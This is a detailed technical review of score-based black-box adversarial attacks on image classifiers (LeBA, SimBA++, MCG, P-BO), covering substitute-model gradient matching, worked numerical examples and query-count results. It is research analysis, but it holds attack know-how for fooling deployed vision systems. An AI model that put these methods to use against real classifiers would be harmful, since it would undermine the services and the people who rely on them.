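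The estimate is probably somewhat high for the image as a whole, because SimBA+ chooses spots where the substitute's gradient is large, and the target's gradient is unlikely to be equally large at all of them. Cheng and colleagues avoid this kind of bias by measuring slopes in random directions to estimate the length of the target's gradient, but this takes additional queries, which LeBA's estimate doesn't need.

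### A worked example

A very small case shows what an update does. Suppose that an image has only two pixel values and that the substitute is linear:

$$\log S(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + c.$$

The gradient of a linear function equals its weights at every point. Suppose the weights are (−0.5, −0.5) and $\gamma$ is 1. The attacker raises the first pixel value by 0.1, a step of (0.1, 0), and the target's log-probability changes by −0.2.

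- The substitute predicts a change of −0.5 × 0.1 = −0.05.
- The error is −0.05 − (−0.2) = 0.15, and the backward loss is 0.15² = 0.0225.
- The loss changes with the first weight at a rate of 2 × 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.03, and with the second at 2 × 0.15 × 0 = 0.
- With a learning rate of 10, the first weight moves to −0.5 − 10 × 0.03 = −0.8. The second stays at −0.5.

The substitute now predicts −0.08 for the same step, and the error has fallen from 0.15 to 0.12. Repeating the update would reduce the error by a fifth each time, and the first weight would approach −2, which is the slope that the query measured. (The learning rate of 10 only makes the numbers easy to see. The default in *run_attack.py* is 0.005.)

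The second weight did not move because the query carried no information about the second pixel. Changing only the first weight can make the substitute's gradient point in a worse direction overall. Suppose the target's hidden gradient is (−2, −4), so that the second pixel matters twice as much as the first. The update brings the first weight closer to its true value but lowers the cosine between the two gradients from 0.95 to 0.85. SimBA+ would now choose the first pixel 62% of the time instead of 50%, although the second is the better choice.

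Training on several directions at once, with a suitable $\gamma$, prevents this. Suppose the attacker also raises the second pixel by 0.1 from the same image and sees the score change by −0.4. The original substitute predicts −0.05 for each step, so its predictions total 0.1 in magnitude, while the observed changes total 0.6. If the attacker sets $\gamma$ to the ratio of these totals, 1/6, the training targets become −0.033 and −0.067. In magnitude, the substitute's prediction is then too large for the first pixel and too small for the second. One update with the same learning rate moves the weights to about (−0.483, −0.517) and raises the cosine from 0.949 to 0.959, a small improvement in the gradient's direction.

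### Why this training needs a second derivative

In ordinary fine-tuning, the loss depends on the substitute's output. The computer runs the image through the network, then uses backpropagation, a single backward pass through the same operations, to find how the output would change with each weight.

In gradient matching, the loss depends on $g_S$, which is already a derivative. To reduce the loss, the attacker has to know how the slope with respect to the pixels would change with each weight $\theta$:

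$$\frac{\partial g_S}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial^2 \log S(x)}{\partial \theta\, \partial x}.$$

The "High-Order" in the method's name refers to this second derivative. It was trivial in the linear example because each weight was one entry of the gradient. With more layers, the weights affect the gradient jointly. If the first layer multiplies a pixel value by $a$ and the next multiplies the result by $b$, the slope is $ab$, so changing $a$ affects the slope by an amount that depends on $b$.

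The calculation takes four steps:

1. Run the image through the substitute to get $\log S(x)$.
2. Backpropagate to the pixels to get $g_S$, and keep a record of every operation on the way.
3. Multiply $g_S$ by the step and work out the loss.
4. Backpropagate from the loss to the weights, through the operations of both step 2 and step 1.

PyTorch and TensorFlow, two widely used machine learning libraries, can do this automatically. They calculate only the combination of second derivatives that the loss requires, without writing out the full table, which would have some 16 trillion entries for a 299 by 299 pixel colour image and a ResNet-152 with about 60 million weights.

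Gradient matching still takes more computation than ordinary fine-tuning. A full backward pass takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass, so if a forward pass is one unit, an ordinary training step takes about three units per image. Gradient matching takes about six: one for the forward pass, about one to backpropagate to the pixels, and about four to backpropagate through both of these. It also needs more memory, because it has to store the intermediate results of the first backward pass as well as those of the forward pass. This is a rough estimate, and Yang and colleagues report query counts but no training times.

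An attacker could avoid the second derivative by running both images of a pair through the substitute and training it to match the target's difference in $\log S$ between them. This would probably save memory but little arithmetic, since each pair would involve two ordinary training steps. It would also fit the substitute's average slope along the step, whereas TIMI and SimBA+ use the gradient at a single image. Yang and colleagues do not report trying this.

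Lord and colleagues consider the separate training step a complication, which their own attack avoids by keeping its substitute fixed. They also note that LeBA accepts only one substitute. This is a limitation because attacks that use several tend to transfer better.

### How far one correction can reach

The target's gradient at a single image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 unknown entries. A batch of 24 pairs gives at most 24 equations about them. The batch usually tests fewer than 24 separate directions, because a failed step and its opposite test the same one. At SimBA's usual rate, 24 pairs cover only 16 or 17 directions. The equations also describe gradients at different images, since the image changes whenever a step succeeds.

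If the substitute were linear with one weight per pixel value, as in the worked example, so few measurements would be of almost no use, because an update could correct only the weights for the pixels the attacker had just tested. To improve the substitute's gradient at other pixels, an update has to change weights that affect many pixels at once.

The same example with a shared weight shows how this works. Suppose the substitute has a single weight $a$ for both pixels:

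$$\log S(x) = -a(x_1 + x_2) + c.$$

With $a = 0.5$, the substitute's gradient is again (−0.5, −0.5), and it again predicts a score change of −0.05 for the step (0.1, 0). The same query and learning rate now move $a$ to 0.8, so the gradient becomes (−0.8, −0.8). The update has changed the substitute's slope for the second pixel, although the attacker hasn't tested that pixel. If the target's gradient is (−2, −2), this brings the slope closer to the correct value without another query. If the target's gradient is (−2, 1), raising the second pixel makes the target *more* confident in the true class, and the update has moved the substitute's slope further from the correct value.

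Convolutional networks share weights by applying the same small filters at every position in an image. An update that changes the substitute's response to a patch of fur in one corner therefore also changes its response to similar fur elsewhere, including in later images. A few measurements on one photograph of a dog could improve the substitute's gradient on another if the substitute and target differ in a consistent way, such as one relying more on texture. If their differences are specific to each image, the update will mostly fit details that never recur.

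Sharing also allows an update to do damage. All 24 pairs come from small changes to one photograph, and the attacker deletes them after each update, so LeBA neither replays earlier queries nor uses ordinary images to balance the new ones. In this respect, its training data are even narrower than the data that harmed the CIFAR-10 substitutes in the hybrid batch attack.

However, gradient matching may be less likely than the hybrid batch attack's retraining to make a substitute robust to small changes that still fool the target. LeBA's backward loss trains the substitute to respond to a small change whenever the target does, and to respond more strongly where the target is more sensitive.

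## How many queries does gradient matching save?

On ordinary ImageNet networks, gradient matching lowered the mean number of queries per successful attack by 5% to 18%. Yang and colleagues measured this by running SimBA++ and LeBA on the same images. The two attacks differ only in that LeBA updates the substitute. Repeated runs gave consistent results on four of the five targets. But the fixed substitute alone saved far more queries than updating it did. In targeted attacks, the updates produced more successes but didn't reduce the number of queries per seed.

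### What updating adds to a fixed substitute

The main test used untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images that Cheng and colleagues had also attacked. The L2 limit was 16.37, each image had at most 10,000 queries, and the substitute was a ResNet-152. Yang and colleagues averaged the results over three runs. Their version of plain SimBA already changes blurred spots instead of single pixel values, so the difference between SimBA and SimBA+ reflects only the use of the substitute's gradient to choose spots. SimBA++ adds regular transfer attacks, and LeBA also adds updates to the substitute. The means in the table cover only successful attacks.

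| Target | SimBA | SimBA+ | SimBA++ | LeBA | Saved by updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-V3 | 874.5 | 725.2 | 295.7 | 243.8 | 17.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 873.9 | 717.0 | 187.3 | 178.7 | 4.6% |
| VGG-16 | 423.3 | 365.9 | 166.0 | 145.5 | 12.3% |
| Inception-V4 | 1,149.8 | 946.2 | 420.2 | 347.4 | 17.3% |
| Inception-ResNet-V2 | 1,516.1 | 1,234.7 | 555.1 | 514.2 | 7.4% |

Adding transfer attacks, which needs no learning, cut the average query counts by 55% to 74%. On Inception-V3, it saved about 430 queries per success, and updating the substitute models saved another 52. On ResNet-50, adding transfer attacks saved 530 queries and updating saved another 9.

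The strongest version of Cheng and colleagues' steered search averaged 637.4 queries on Inception-V3. LeBA needed 62% fewer than that, but SimBA++, which keeps its substitute model fixed, already needed 54% fewer.

Updating looks somewhat better when the mean query count includes failed attacks. By that measure, it saved 110 queries per seed on Inception-V4, 115 on Inception-ResNet-V2, 71 on Inception-V3, 20 on VGG-16 and 9 on ResNet-50. The success rate also rose with updating, from 98.3% to 98.7% on Inception-V4 and from 95.8% to 96.6% on Inception-ResNet-V2. On Inception-ResNet-V2, the eight additional successes per 1,000 images account for about 80 of the 115 queries saved.

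The supplement to Yang and colleagues' paper lists the three runs of each method separately. On four targets, every LeBA run had a lower mean query count, with failures included, than every SimBA++ run. On ResNet-50 the runs overlap (179.8, 186.5 and 195.4 for LeBA; 192.6, 194.4 and 204.3 for SimBA++), so the small gain there could be chance. All the runs attacked the same 1,000 images, so they show how much the search's random choices affect the result but not how much the choice of images does.

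Gradient matching probably helped least on ResNet-50 because the substitute was a larger network of the same family and had little left to learn. TIMI alone fooled ResNet-50 on 68.6% of the images, but these images hardly affect the percentage saved, because each takes only a query or two and adds almost nothing to either average. LeBA also had plenty of query results to train the substitute on. It made about 188,000 queries to ResNet-50, compared with about 155,000 to VGG-16, where the percentage saved was nearly three times as large.

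Square Attack, the random search mentioned earlier, uses no substitute model but did slightly better than LeBA on VGG-16. It succeeded on every image with an average of 142.3 queries, while LeBA averaged 145.5 when it succeeded and 155.4 with failures included. On the other four targets, LeBA was clearly ahead of Square Attack, but so was SimBA++.

### Do the learned weights help with new images?

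The averages for LeBA combine two possible benefits, since an update may help with both the rest of the current image and later images. To test the second, Yang and colleagues froze the substitute's weights after the first 1,000 images and attacked another 1,000, chosen at random from those that Inception-V3 classified correctly. They ran SimBA++ on the new images twice, once with the substitute's original weights and once with the learned ones.

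They also ran the frozen weights again on the first set of photographs, where the substitute had already trained on searches from the same images. The last column below gives the saving on that set. All figures are means over successful attacks.

| Target | New images, original weights | New images, learned weights | Saved on new images | Saved on the training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-V3 | 183.0 | 151.3 | 17% | 22% |
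| ResNet-50 | 110.4 | 97.2 | 12% | 8% |
| VGG-16 | 98.6 | 96.2 | 2% | 17% |
| Inception-V4 | 245.1 | 215.9 | 12% | 23% |
| Inception-ResNet-V2 | 325.8 | 290.8 | 11% | 8% |

The new images were easier for every attack, but the learned weights still helped on four of the targets, so the substitute had learned some of the ways it differs from the target across images. Most of the saving carried over for Inception-V3. Almost none did for VGG-16, as we would expect if the updates had mainly fitted the photographs in the first set. The remaining gap of 2.4 queries on VGG-16 is also smaller than the spread between repeated runs of SimBA++ on that model, which was 5.6 queries on the first set.

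The result on Inception-V3 also suggests that narrow training data does not necessarily spoil the substitute. LeBA made about 302,000 queries to that target, enough for roughly 12,000 updates, and the attack with the learned weights still took fewer queries than before. In the hybrid batch attack, by contrast, the CIFAR-10 substitutes deteriorated.

Yang and colleagues think this could allow lifelong learning, with each attacked image making the next one easier to attack. Their experiment doesn't show this, because it measured the weights at only one point. Plotting queries against the number of images already attacked would show whether the gain keeps growing, levels off early or eventually reverses.

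### Which parts of the training matter?

Yang and colleagues removed or replaced parts of LeBA one at a time, always with Inception-V3 as the target and ResNet-152 as the substitute. One variant keeps the substitute fixed and adds a U-Net, a network that turns an image into another of the same size. The U-Net receives the substitute's gradient and learns a correction to add to it, using the same losses as LeBA.

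| Version | Success | Mean over successes | Failure-inclusive mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updating (SimBA++) | 99.2% | 295.7 | 373.3 |
| Fixed substitute with a U-Net | 99.2% | 286.5 | 364.2 |
| Forward loss only | 99.4% | 276.8 | 335.1 |
| Backward loss only | 99.4% | 257.8 | 316.3 |
| Both losses, $\gamma$ fixed at 1 | 99.1% | 250.4 | 338.1 |
| Both losses, $\gamma$ fixed at 3 | 99.2% | 248.3 | 326.4 |
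| Full LeBA | 99.4% | 243.8 | 302.3 |

The full method saves 71 queries per seed. The backward loss, which trains the gradient directly, saves 57 on its own, and the forward loss, which is close to ordinary fine-tuning on by-product data, saves 38. The forward loss needs no second derivative, so by the rough estimate given earlier, an attacker using it alone could get about half the benefit with half the arithmetic per update.

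Fixing the scale factor $\gamma$ at 1 adds fewer than 7 queries to the mean over successful attacks, but 36 to the mean that includes failures, which is half of what updating the substitute model had saved. The two increases differ because fixing $\gamma$ lowers the success rate from 99.4% to 99.1%, or by about three images in 1,000. That is weak evidence for adjusting $\gamma$ during the attack, although the adjustment takes no queries and almost no computation.

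The U-Net saved only 9 queries. Yang and colleagues conclude that a network trained from scratch cannot easily learn to approximate the target's gradient. This fits the earlier point about shared weights, since a new U-Net has no trained filters to adjust and must build them from only 24 score changes at a time.

None of these experiments measured how closely the substitute's gradient matched the target's. The targets were public networks, so Yang and colleagues could have calculated the cosine between the two gradients before and after training, but they report only query counts and success rates. Some of the benefit may therefore come from something other than gradient matching. For example, a substitute that keeps changing also gives the attacker a different transfer attack each time, which might help a stalled search make progress.

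### Starting from a different substitute

Yang and colleagues repeated the attack on Inception-V3 with three other substitutes.

| Substitute | Mean over successes, fixed | Mean over successes, tuned | Failure-inclusive mean, fixed | Failure-inclusive mean, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 295.7 | 243.8 | 373.3 | 302.3 |
| ResNet-101 | 288.6 | 231.6 | 366.3 | 290.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 279.6 | 236.3 | 357.4 | 304.6 |
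| VGG-16 | 336.6 | 337.8 | 462.2 | 424.8 |

The paper concludes that updating improves efficiency with every substitute model and that the method is not sensitive to which substitute is used. However, the mean query count for successful attacks rose slightly with VGG-16, which contradicts the first conclusion. The mean that includes failed attacks fell by 37 queries because the success rate rose from 98.7% to 99.1%.

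Both can happen at once because the extra images on which LeBA succeeds are probably difficult. Suppose the four extra successes per 1,000 images took 5,000 queries each. The other 987 would then have averaged about 319 queries instead of 336.6, or 5% fewer, and the overall mean over successes would still have risen to 337.8. Other ways of dividing the total are possible, but this one shows that the average can rise even when the attack needs fewer queries on most images.

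VGG-16 was the worst of the four substitutes before tuning and had the most room to improve, yet it improved the least. Even after tuning, it required more queries than any of the untuned ResNets. An attacker who can choose among published networks would therefore save more queries here by choosing a ResNet than by tuning VGG-16. Among the untuned ResNets, replacing ResNet-152 with the smaller ResNet-50 saved 16 queries.

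### More successes at a higher average cost

An independent test produced the same pattern on a larger scale. Chen and colleagues, who developed QueryNet, ran SimBA++ and LeBA against a ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet images. They used an L-infinity limit, whereas Yang and colleagues had designed and tested their attack only for L2. They ran each attack twice, once with exact pixel values and once with every query rounded to the 256 brightness levels of an ordinary image file. Most deployed classifiers accept only rounded values, and the rounding removes part of each small step.

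With a perturbation limit of 16/255 and ordinary image files, SimBA++ reduced the network's accuracy from 87.9% to 29.0%, and LeBA, which also updates the substitute model, reduced it to 11.9%. Over successful attacks, LeBA's mean query count was about a third higher than SimBA++'s (538.8 against 405.3), but its median was lower (45 against 56). When failed attacks are counted too, and images the network mislabelled from the start are left out, LeBA's mean was about 1,820 queries against 3,570 for SimBA++.

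With exact pixel values, the mean number of queries over successful attacks fell from 140.6 to 120.6. When the same calculation includes failures, the mean fell from about 590 to about 240. These savings are far larger than the 4% that Yang and colleagues found for ResNet-50, probably because SimBA++ failed on only one image in 1,000 under their L2 limit, which left very few failures to prevent. Under the L-infinity limit, it failed on nearly 5% of the images with exact values and on a third with rounded ones. Chen and colleagues ran each attack only once, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

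In targeted attacks, the extra successes were not enough to lower the number of queries per seed. These results come from Yang and colleagues' reply to a peer reviewer, who had objected that they tested only untargeted attacks. The figures are for Inception-V3 under the same limit of 10,000 queries. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

| Attack | Success | Mean over successes | Failure-inclusive mean | Queries per example found |
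|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | 48.3% | 6,465.4 | 8,293 | 17,169 |
| SimBA++ | 60.1% | 3,472.6 | 6,077 | 10,112 |
| LeBA | 66.7% | 4,197.7 | 6,130 | 9,190 |

(The means in the reply must leave out failures. In the case of SimBA++, the 39.9% of seeds that failed would alone add 3,990 queries to an average that included them.)

Updating raised the success rate by 6.6 percentage points and left the number of queries per seed almost unchanged, at about 6,100. An attacker with a list of seeds would get more adversarial examples from about the same number of queries, so each example would take about 9% fewer queries. An attacker who cares about one particular image would have a better chance of success but would use about as many queries on average.

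The extra successes, even if they were difficult, cannot fully explain LeBA's higher average this time. Suppose that, out of 1,000 seeds, LeBA succeeds on the 601 that SimBA++ can solve and on 66 more. Even if each of the 66 took the full 10,000 queries, the other 601 would have to average about 3,560, slightly more than the 3,472.6 that SimBA++ averaged. If the 66 took fewer queries, the average for the other 601 would have to be even higher. So unless the two attacks succeeded on rather different seeds, updating the substitute slowed the search on some seeds that the attack would have solved with a fixed one.

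The reply cited the targeted figures as confirmation that both the transfer attacks and the updating remain effective. This is clearly right for the transfer attacks, which cut the failure-inclusive mean by more than 2,200 queries, but for the updating it holds only for the success rate. The reply also omitted the number of images, which matters because a gap of 6.6 points is about three standard errors with 1,000 images but only one with 100.

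Yang and colleagues promised reviewers fuller results with a limit of 60,000 queries. Those would have been useful, because the attack still fails on a third of the seeds at 10,000 queries, and nobody knows how many queries those seeds would need. The published supplement contains no targeted results.

### What the reviewers disputed

The four reviewers of Yang and colleagues' paper at NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that published it, agreed that the attack performed well but disagreed about how valuable the updating was. The fourth reviewer considered the updating the novel part and raised their score to 6 out of 10 after reading Yang and colleagues' reply. The third reviewer gave the paper a 4 and did not change the score.

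The third reviewer objected, among other things, that the gain was small, about 14% on average. (The published means over successes give 12%.) The reviewer thought the main advance came from combining two existing attacks, TIMI and SimBA, and that fine-tuning added too little to be an interesting contribution. Yang and colleagues replied that the improvement appeared in all their experiments and was hard to obtain because the combined attack, SimBA++, had already beaten earlier methods by a wide margin. Both descriptions fit the figures. SimBA++ leaves fewer queries for the updates to save, and any real attacker who already has a good fixed substitute is in the same situation.

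The reviewer also complained that LeBA is useful only to someone who wants to attack many images at once, perhaps 1,000, which the reviewer thought unrealistic. The reply was that learning takes effect as soon as the search begins, not after 1,000 images. The reviewer was not persuaded, because the reported savings still came from a substitute that had learned from many images.

LeBA's attacker works on one image at a time and carries the weights forward, so it doesn't need all the images at once. The more important question is how many images it takes before the updates are useful. Two of Yang and colleagues' results give a rough answer. On the first 1,000 images, LeBA saved 52 queries per success on Inception-V3 while it was still learning, and the frozen final weights saved 65 on the same images. The average saving during learning was therefore 80% of the final saving, whereas it would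 have been about half if the benefit had grown steadily from zero. On the other targets it was between 57% and 91%, so the benefit seems to arrive fairly early, which supports Yang and colleagues.

An attacker with a single image may not benefit. LeBA is the same as SimBA++ until its first update takes effect, after roughly 30 queries, and many images need no more than that. Difficult images might benefit, but testing this would require resetting the substitute to its original weights before each image, and Yang and colleagues report no such test. Lord and colleagues don't settle the question either, because they trained LeBA on 1,000 other images before measuring it.

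Another reviewer wanted a clearer explanation of why the updates work, since the ablations only show that they do. The meta-review explained why Yang and colleagues' paper was accepted. It described the work as a collection of tricks for improving SimBA, as some reviewers had, but said that results this strong would be an important baseline for later work.

The third reviewer also questioned whether a real attacker would have such a good substitute. Researchers usually attack one ImageNet network with another trained on the same photographs, but someone attacking an ad-detection system, for example, may find no published network for the task. This objection applies to every attack that uses a substitute, but especially to updating, which should help most when the substitute is poor. VGG-16 was the only weak substitute in these experiments, and it improved less than the good ones.

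## What can be corrected without retraining the whole substitute?

LeBA adjusts the whole substitute using 24 score changes at a time, and the hybrid batch attack retrained whole networks on near-copies of a few photographs. A smaller correction should need less data and leave more of the original network intact. The MCG attack retrains only the substitute's last three layers. P-BO changes none of the weights and instead learns, for each image, how the target's loss differs from the substitute's. Yang and colleagues' U-Net also left the substitute fixed, but it saved few queries. MCG and P-BO both need far fewer queries than the searches they build on, although retraining the substitute accounts for only about 9% of MCG's reduction.

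### Updating the last three layers

*Generalizable Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Meta Learning*, by Yin, Zhang and colleagues, describes the Meta Conditional Generator (MCG), a network that takes a photograph and random numbers and produces a perturbation for that photograph. The attacker trains the generator against the substitute beforehand, so this training takes no queries. The attacker aims to find starting weights from which a few quick updates will adapt the generator to any new image.

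The attack then repeats the following cycle:

1. Query the target with the new photograph and record its scores.
2. Update the substitute on these scores and on the stored scores for earlier photographs and their adversarial versions.
3. Adapt the generator to the new photograph by attacking the updated substitute.
4. Generate a perturbation and query the target with the result. If it fails, start an ordinary search, such as Square Attack, from there.
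5. Store the adversarial example and its scores for the next cycle.

For an earlier photograph $x$ and its adversarial version $x'$, the loss in step 2 is

$$L = -\sum_i f_i(x') \log g_i(x') - \sum_i f_i(x) \log g_i(x),$$

where $f_i$ and $g_i$ are the probabilities that the target and the substitute give to class $i$. The new photograph has no adversarial version yet, so it contributes only the second term. Each term is smallest when the two sets of probabilities agree. If the target gives an altered cat 0.55 for "dog" and 0.40 for "cat", the substitute has to learn both numbers.

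This loss pairs every adversarial example with an unmodified photograph, so about half the training images are ordinary ones. Suya and colleagues proposed a mixture close to this for the hybrid batch attack but did not test it. Each training batch draws on four photographs, and the loss uses one adversarial version of each, whereas the hybrid batch attack trained on images from hundreds of steps of the same search.

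Yin and colleagues freeze all but the last three layers. Their ImageNet substitute is a ResNet-50, so if each convolution counts as a layer, 47 of its 50 layers stay as they were. This limits what an update can do to the gradient. Let $h_k(x)$ be the outputs of the frozen layers, which we can call features. By the chain rule, the substitute's gradient for the true class $y$ is

$$\nabla_x \log g_y(x) = \sum_k \frac{\partial \log g_y}{\partial h_k}\, \nabla_x h_k(x).$$

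Updating only the last layers changes the multiplier on each feature but not the pixels the feature responds to. Suppose an image has three pixel values and the substitute has two features, with gradients (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1). With a multiplier of −2 on each, the substitute's gradient is (−2, −2, −2). If the target's gradient is (−1, −3, −1), the cosine between them is 0.87. Changing the multipliers to −1 and −2 gives (−1, −2, −2) and raises the cosine to 0.90. No other multipliers do better, because the second feature weights the last two pixels equally. The update can make the substitute rely more on texture and less on outline, for example, but it cannot add a feature that the substitute lacks.

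Freezing should also reduce forgetting, and it saves computation because the attacker doesn't have to backpropagate through the frozen layers. Yin and colleagues report no comparison with updating every layer, so it is unknown how much freezing reduces forgetting.

### How much the tuning adds to MCG

MCG can supply the starting point for many searches. The table shows its effect on the mean number of queries per successful Square Attack. Each pixel value could change by at most 0.031 on CIFAR-10 and 0.05 on ImageNet, and at least 99% of attacks succeeded in every case.

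| Target | Untargeted, Square | Untargeted, with MCG | Targeted, Square | Targeted, with MCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-PreAct-110 | 227.3 | 39.7 | 504.7 | 92.3 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | 342.0 | 57.9 | 827.2 | 141.7 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 72.8 | 31.7 | 1,097.7 | 797.6 |
| ImageNet, Inception-V3 | 210.8 | 123.8 | 1,789.0 | 1,455.2 |

These savings come from using the generator and the tuned substitute together. To separate their effects, Yin and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on two ImageNet target models with the substitute either fixed or tuned. They also tried a simpler generator trained only to imitate perturbations made on the substitute. "First try" is the share of images on which the generated perturbation worked immediately.

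| Version | ResNet-18, first try | ResNet-18, mean | VGG-16, first try | VGG-16, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack alone | – | 72.8 | – | 82.6 |
| Simpler generator | 35.2% | 48.6 | 46.1% | 39.1 |
| Full generator, fixed substitute | 57.9% | 35.3 | 70.4% | 30.0 |
| Full generator, tuned substitute | 60.1% | 31.7 | 71.3% | 24.8 |

Compared with a fixed substitute, tuning reduced the queries per image by 3.6 (10%) on ResNet-18 and 5.2 (17%) on VGG-16. LeBA achieved a similar reduction of 5% to 18% by updating all the weights, but the two attacks are too different to compare directly.

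On VGG-16, tuning the substitute raised the first-try success rate by less than one percentage point, which explains little of the saving in queries. If a first-try success counts as one query, the other images averaged about 99 queries with the fixed substitute and 84 with the tuned one. On that assumption, tuning helped mainly by giving the search a better starting point.

But these are small differences for a test on about 500 images. A saving of 5.2 queries per image is about 2,600 queries in total, and a single difficult image can take up to 10,000. Yin and colleagues report no repeated runs, so we know only that the mean fell on both targets. The counts also seem to leave out the query in step 1, since the median attack took one query. If so, each saving is one query smaller for an attacker who would not otherwise have queried the unmodified photograph.

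Another change to the substitute, the skip gradient method, required no queries or training. It alters how strongly the gradient flows back through different branches of a ResNet. When Yin and colleagues added it to the full attack, the mean fell from 31.7 to 22.9 on ResNet-18, a much larger reduction than tuning gave, and from 24.8 to 22.6 on VGG-16.

The generator can also help when the target and substitute have different classes, which rules out the tuning loss. Yin and colleagues attacked Imagga, a commercial service that tags photographs with more than 3,000 kinds of object. They describe using a pretrained ImageNet substitute to adapt the generator, but do not mention updating the substitute. Square Attack's success rate on 100 photographs rose from 49% to 69% with a limit of 500 queries.

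Zheng and colleagues rank MCG first among the score-based attacks in their benchmark, for both untargeted and targeted attacks. They found P-RGF remarkably close behind. P-RGF, by Cheng, Dong and colleagues, uses a fixed substitute to steer its search. Baoyuan Wu worked on both MCG and the benchmark.

When Song, Go and Jung (2026) reran MCG with at most 100 queries per image in *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, it did much worse on newer kinds of network. It succeeded on 82.6% of images against a ResNet-50, but on only 49.4% against ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network, and 23.8% against Swin, a transformer. MCG's usual ImageNet substitute is itself a ResNet-50, which may explain much of the gap. Any benefit from tuning the substitute did not make up for a large difference in design between it and the target. The attack was also slow,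 taking about 19 hours of preparation and then 17.5 minutes per image, though the substitute's updates were not timed separately.

### Learning the difference between two losses

Prior-guided Bayesian optimization (P-BO) corrects the substitute's predictions without changing the substitute itself. Cheng, Miao and colleagues presented it in *Efficient Black-box Adversarial Attacks via Bayesian Optimization Guided by a Function Prior* (2024). It builds on Bayesian optimization, a standard method for finding the maximum of a function when only a limited number of measurements is practical. Here the function is the target's loss, which the attacker wants to raise.

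Bayesian optimization uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assumes similar inputs have similar values. After each query, the model gives a prediction for every image the attacker has not tried, along with a measure of how uncertain that prediction is. Ordinarily the attacker starts by predicting zero everywhere. In P-BO, the attacker starts from the substitute's loss and uses the Gaussian process only to model the error. The prediction for an image $x$ is

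$$\mu(x) = f'(x) + \mathbf{k}(x)^\top K^{-1}(\mathbf{y} - \mathbf{y}').$$

In this formula, $f'(x)$ is the substitute's loss, $\mathbf{y}$ lists the target's losses on the images queried so far, and $\mathbf{y}'$ lists the substitute's losses on the same images. The vector $\mathbf{k}(x)$ holds the similarity of $x$ to each queried image, and the matrix $K$ holds the similarities between the queried images. Multiplying by $K^{-1}$ keeps nearly identical queries from counting as independent evidence.

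Suppose the attacker can change an image only along one line, with five possible positions, and that the attack succeeds wherever the target's loss is above zero. Let the similarity of two positions be $2^{-d^2}$, where $d$ is the distance between them. This is 1 for the same position, 1/2 for neighbours and 1/16 for positions two apart. The substitute predicts its highest loss, 1.5, at position 2, so the attacker queries there first. The target's loss there is −0.5, so the substitute's error is −2. With one query, $K$ is 1 and the correction at each position is −2 times its similarity to position 2.

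| Position | Substitute's loss | Correction | Corrected prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.0 | −0.125 | −2.125 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | −2 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 1.2 | −1 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.9 | −0.125 | **0.775** |

An attacker using the substitute alone would try position 3 next. With the corrected predictions, the attacker would try position 4 instead, because the substitute's prediction for a position next to 3 has just proved too optimistic.

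The attacker also favors images where the model is uncertain, since a query in an unexplored region could reveal a higher loss than predicted. It next queries the image with the highest $\mu(x) + \beta\sigma(x)$, where $\sigma(x)$ is the model's standard deviation at $x$ and $\beta$ sets the weight given to uncertainty. In the example, $\sigma$ is 0 at position 2, 0.87 at position 3 and almost 1 at position 4. With $\beta = 3$, the value used in the experiments, position 4 is still the best choice.

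On real images, the attacker looks for this maximum by taking 50 gradient steps through the substitute and the Gaussian process together. P-BO avoids training the network but still requires a fair amount of computation for each query.

### How far to trust the substitute

A poor substitute can make the search worse than having none. Cheng, Miao and colleagues show why this might happen with a bound on regret, the gap between the highest loss the attacker could have reached and the loss at the image queried. If $R_T$ is the total regret over $T$ queries, then

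$$R_T \leq \|f - f'\|_k \sqrt{\frac{8\,T\,\gamma_T}{\log(1 + \sigma^{-2})}}.$$

The norm $\|f - f'\|_k$ measures the size of the difference between the two losses and is larger when that difference changes rapidly from one image to the next. Here $\sigma^2$ is an assumed noise level, and $\gamma_T$ depends on the similarity measure and the region searched. Neither depends on the substitute. Without a substitute, the first factor is $\|f\|_k$, so a substitute improves the bound only if the difference between the losses has a smaller norm than the target's loss.

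This is a demanding condition. If both losses have norm 1 and $c$ is the cosine between them, their difference has norm $\sqrt{2 - 2c}$, which is below 1 only when $c$ exceeds 0.5. Unrelated losses would have a cosine near zero, so their difference would have a norm of about 1.41.

P-BO therefore multiplies the substitute's loss by a coefficient $\lambda$. The best value is

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\langle f, f' \rangle_k}{\|f'\|_k^2},$$

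where the top line is the inner product of the two losses. When both have norm 1, $\lambda^*$ equals their cosine and the remaining difference has norm $\sqrt{1 - c^2}$, which is never more than 1. With the right coefficient, then, even a useless substitute does not worsen the bound.

The attacker cannot calculate $\lambda^*$ exactly without knowing the target's loss everywhere, so after each query it estimates $\lambda^*$ by choosing the value that best fits the answers so far. On CIFAR-10, the estimate settled near 0.8. On ImageNet, it was near 0.4, and lower for a transformer target than for convolutional ones, which makes sense because the substitute was convolutional.

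If we treat these estimates as cosines, we can use them to predict when adjusting the coefficient should help. At a cosine of 0.8, relying fully on the substitute gives a difference of 0.63 and the best coefficient gives 0.60, so adjusting the coefficient hardly helps. At 0.4, relying fully on the substitute gives 1.10, which is worse than using no substitute, and the best coefficient gives 0.92. The experiments below show the same pattern.

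The bound doesn't quite cover the attack that Cheng, Miao and colleagues tested. It requires $\beta$ to equal $\|f - f'\|_k$, which an attacker does not know, and they set $\beta$ to 3 throughout. The bound is also an upper limit, so a smaller bound for one substitute doesn't guarantee fewer queries.

### What the correction saves

On CIFAR-10, P-BO succeeded on every image against three target models, using a mean of 15, 19 and 14 queries. Bayesian optimization without a substitute needed 83, 93 and 81 queries and succeeded on at least 99.6% of images. Trusting the substitute fully worked almost as well as adjusting the coefficient, with means of 16, 25 and 14 queries. In targeted attacks on a ResNet-50, using a substitute raised the success rate from 82.7% to 98.7% and reduced the mean number of queries per successful attack from 223 to 34.

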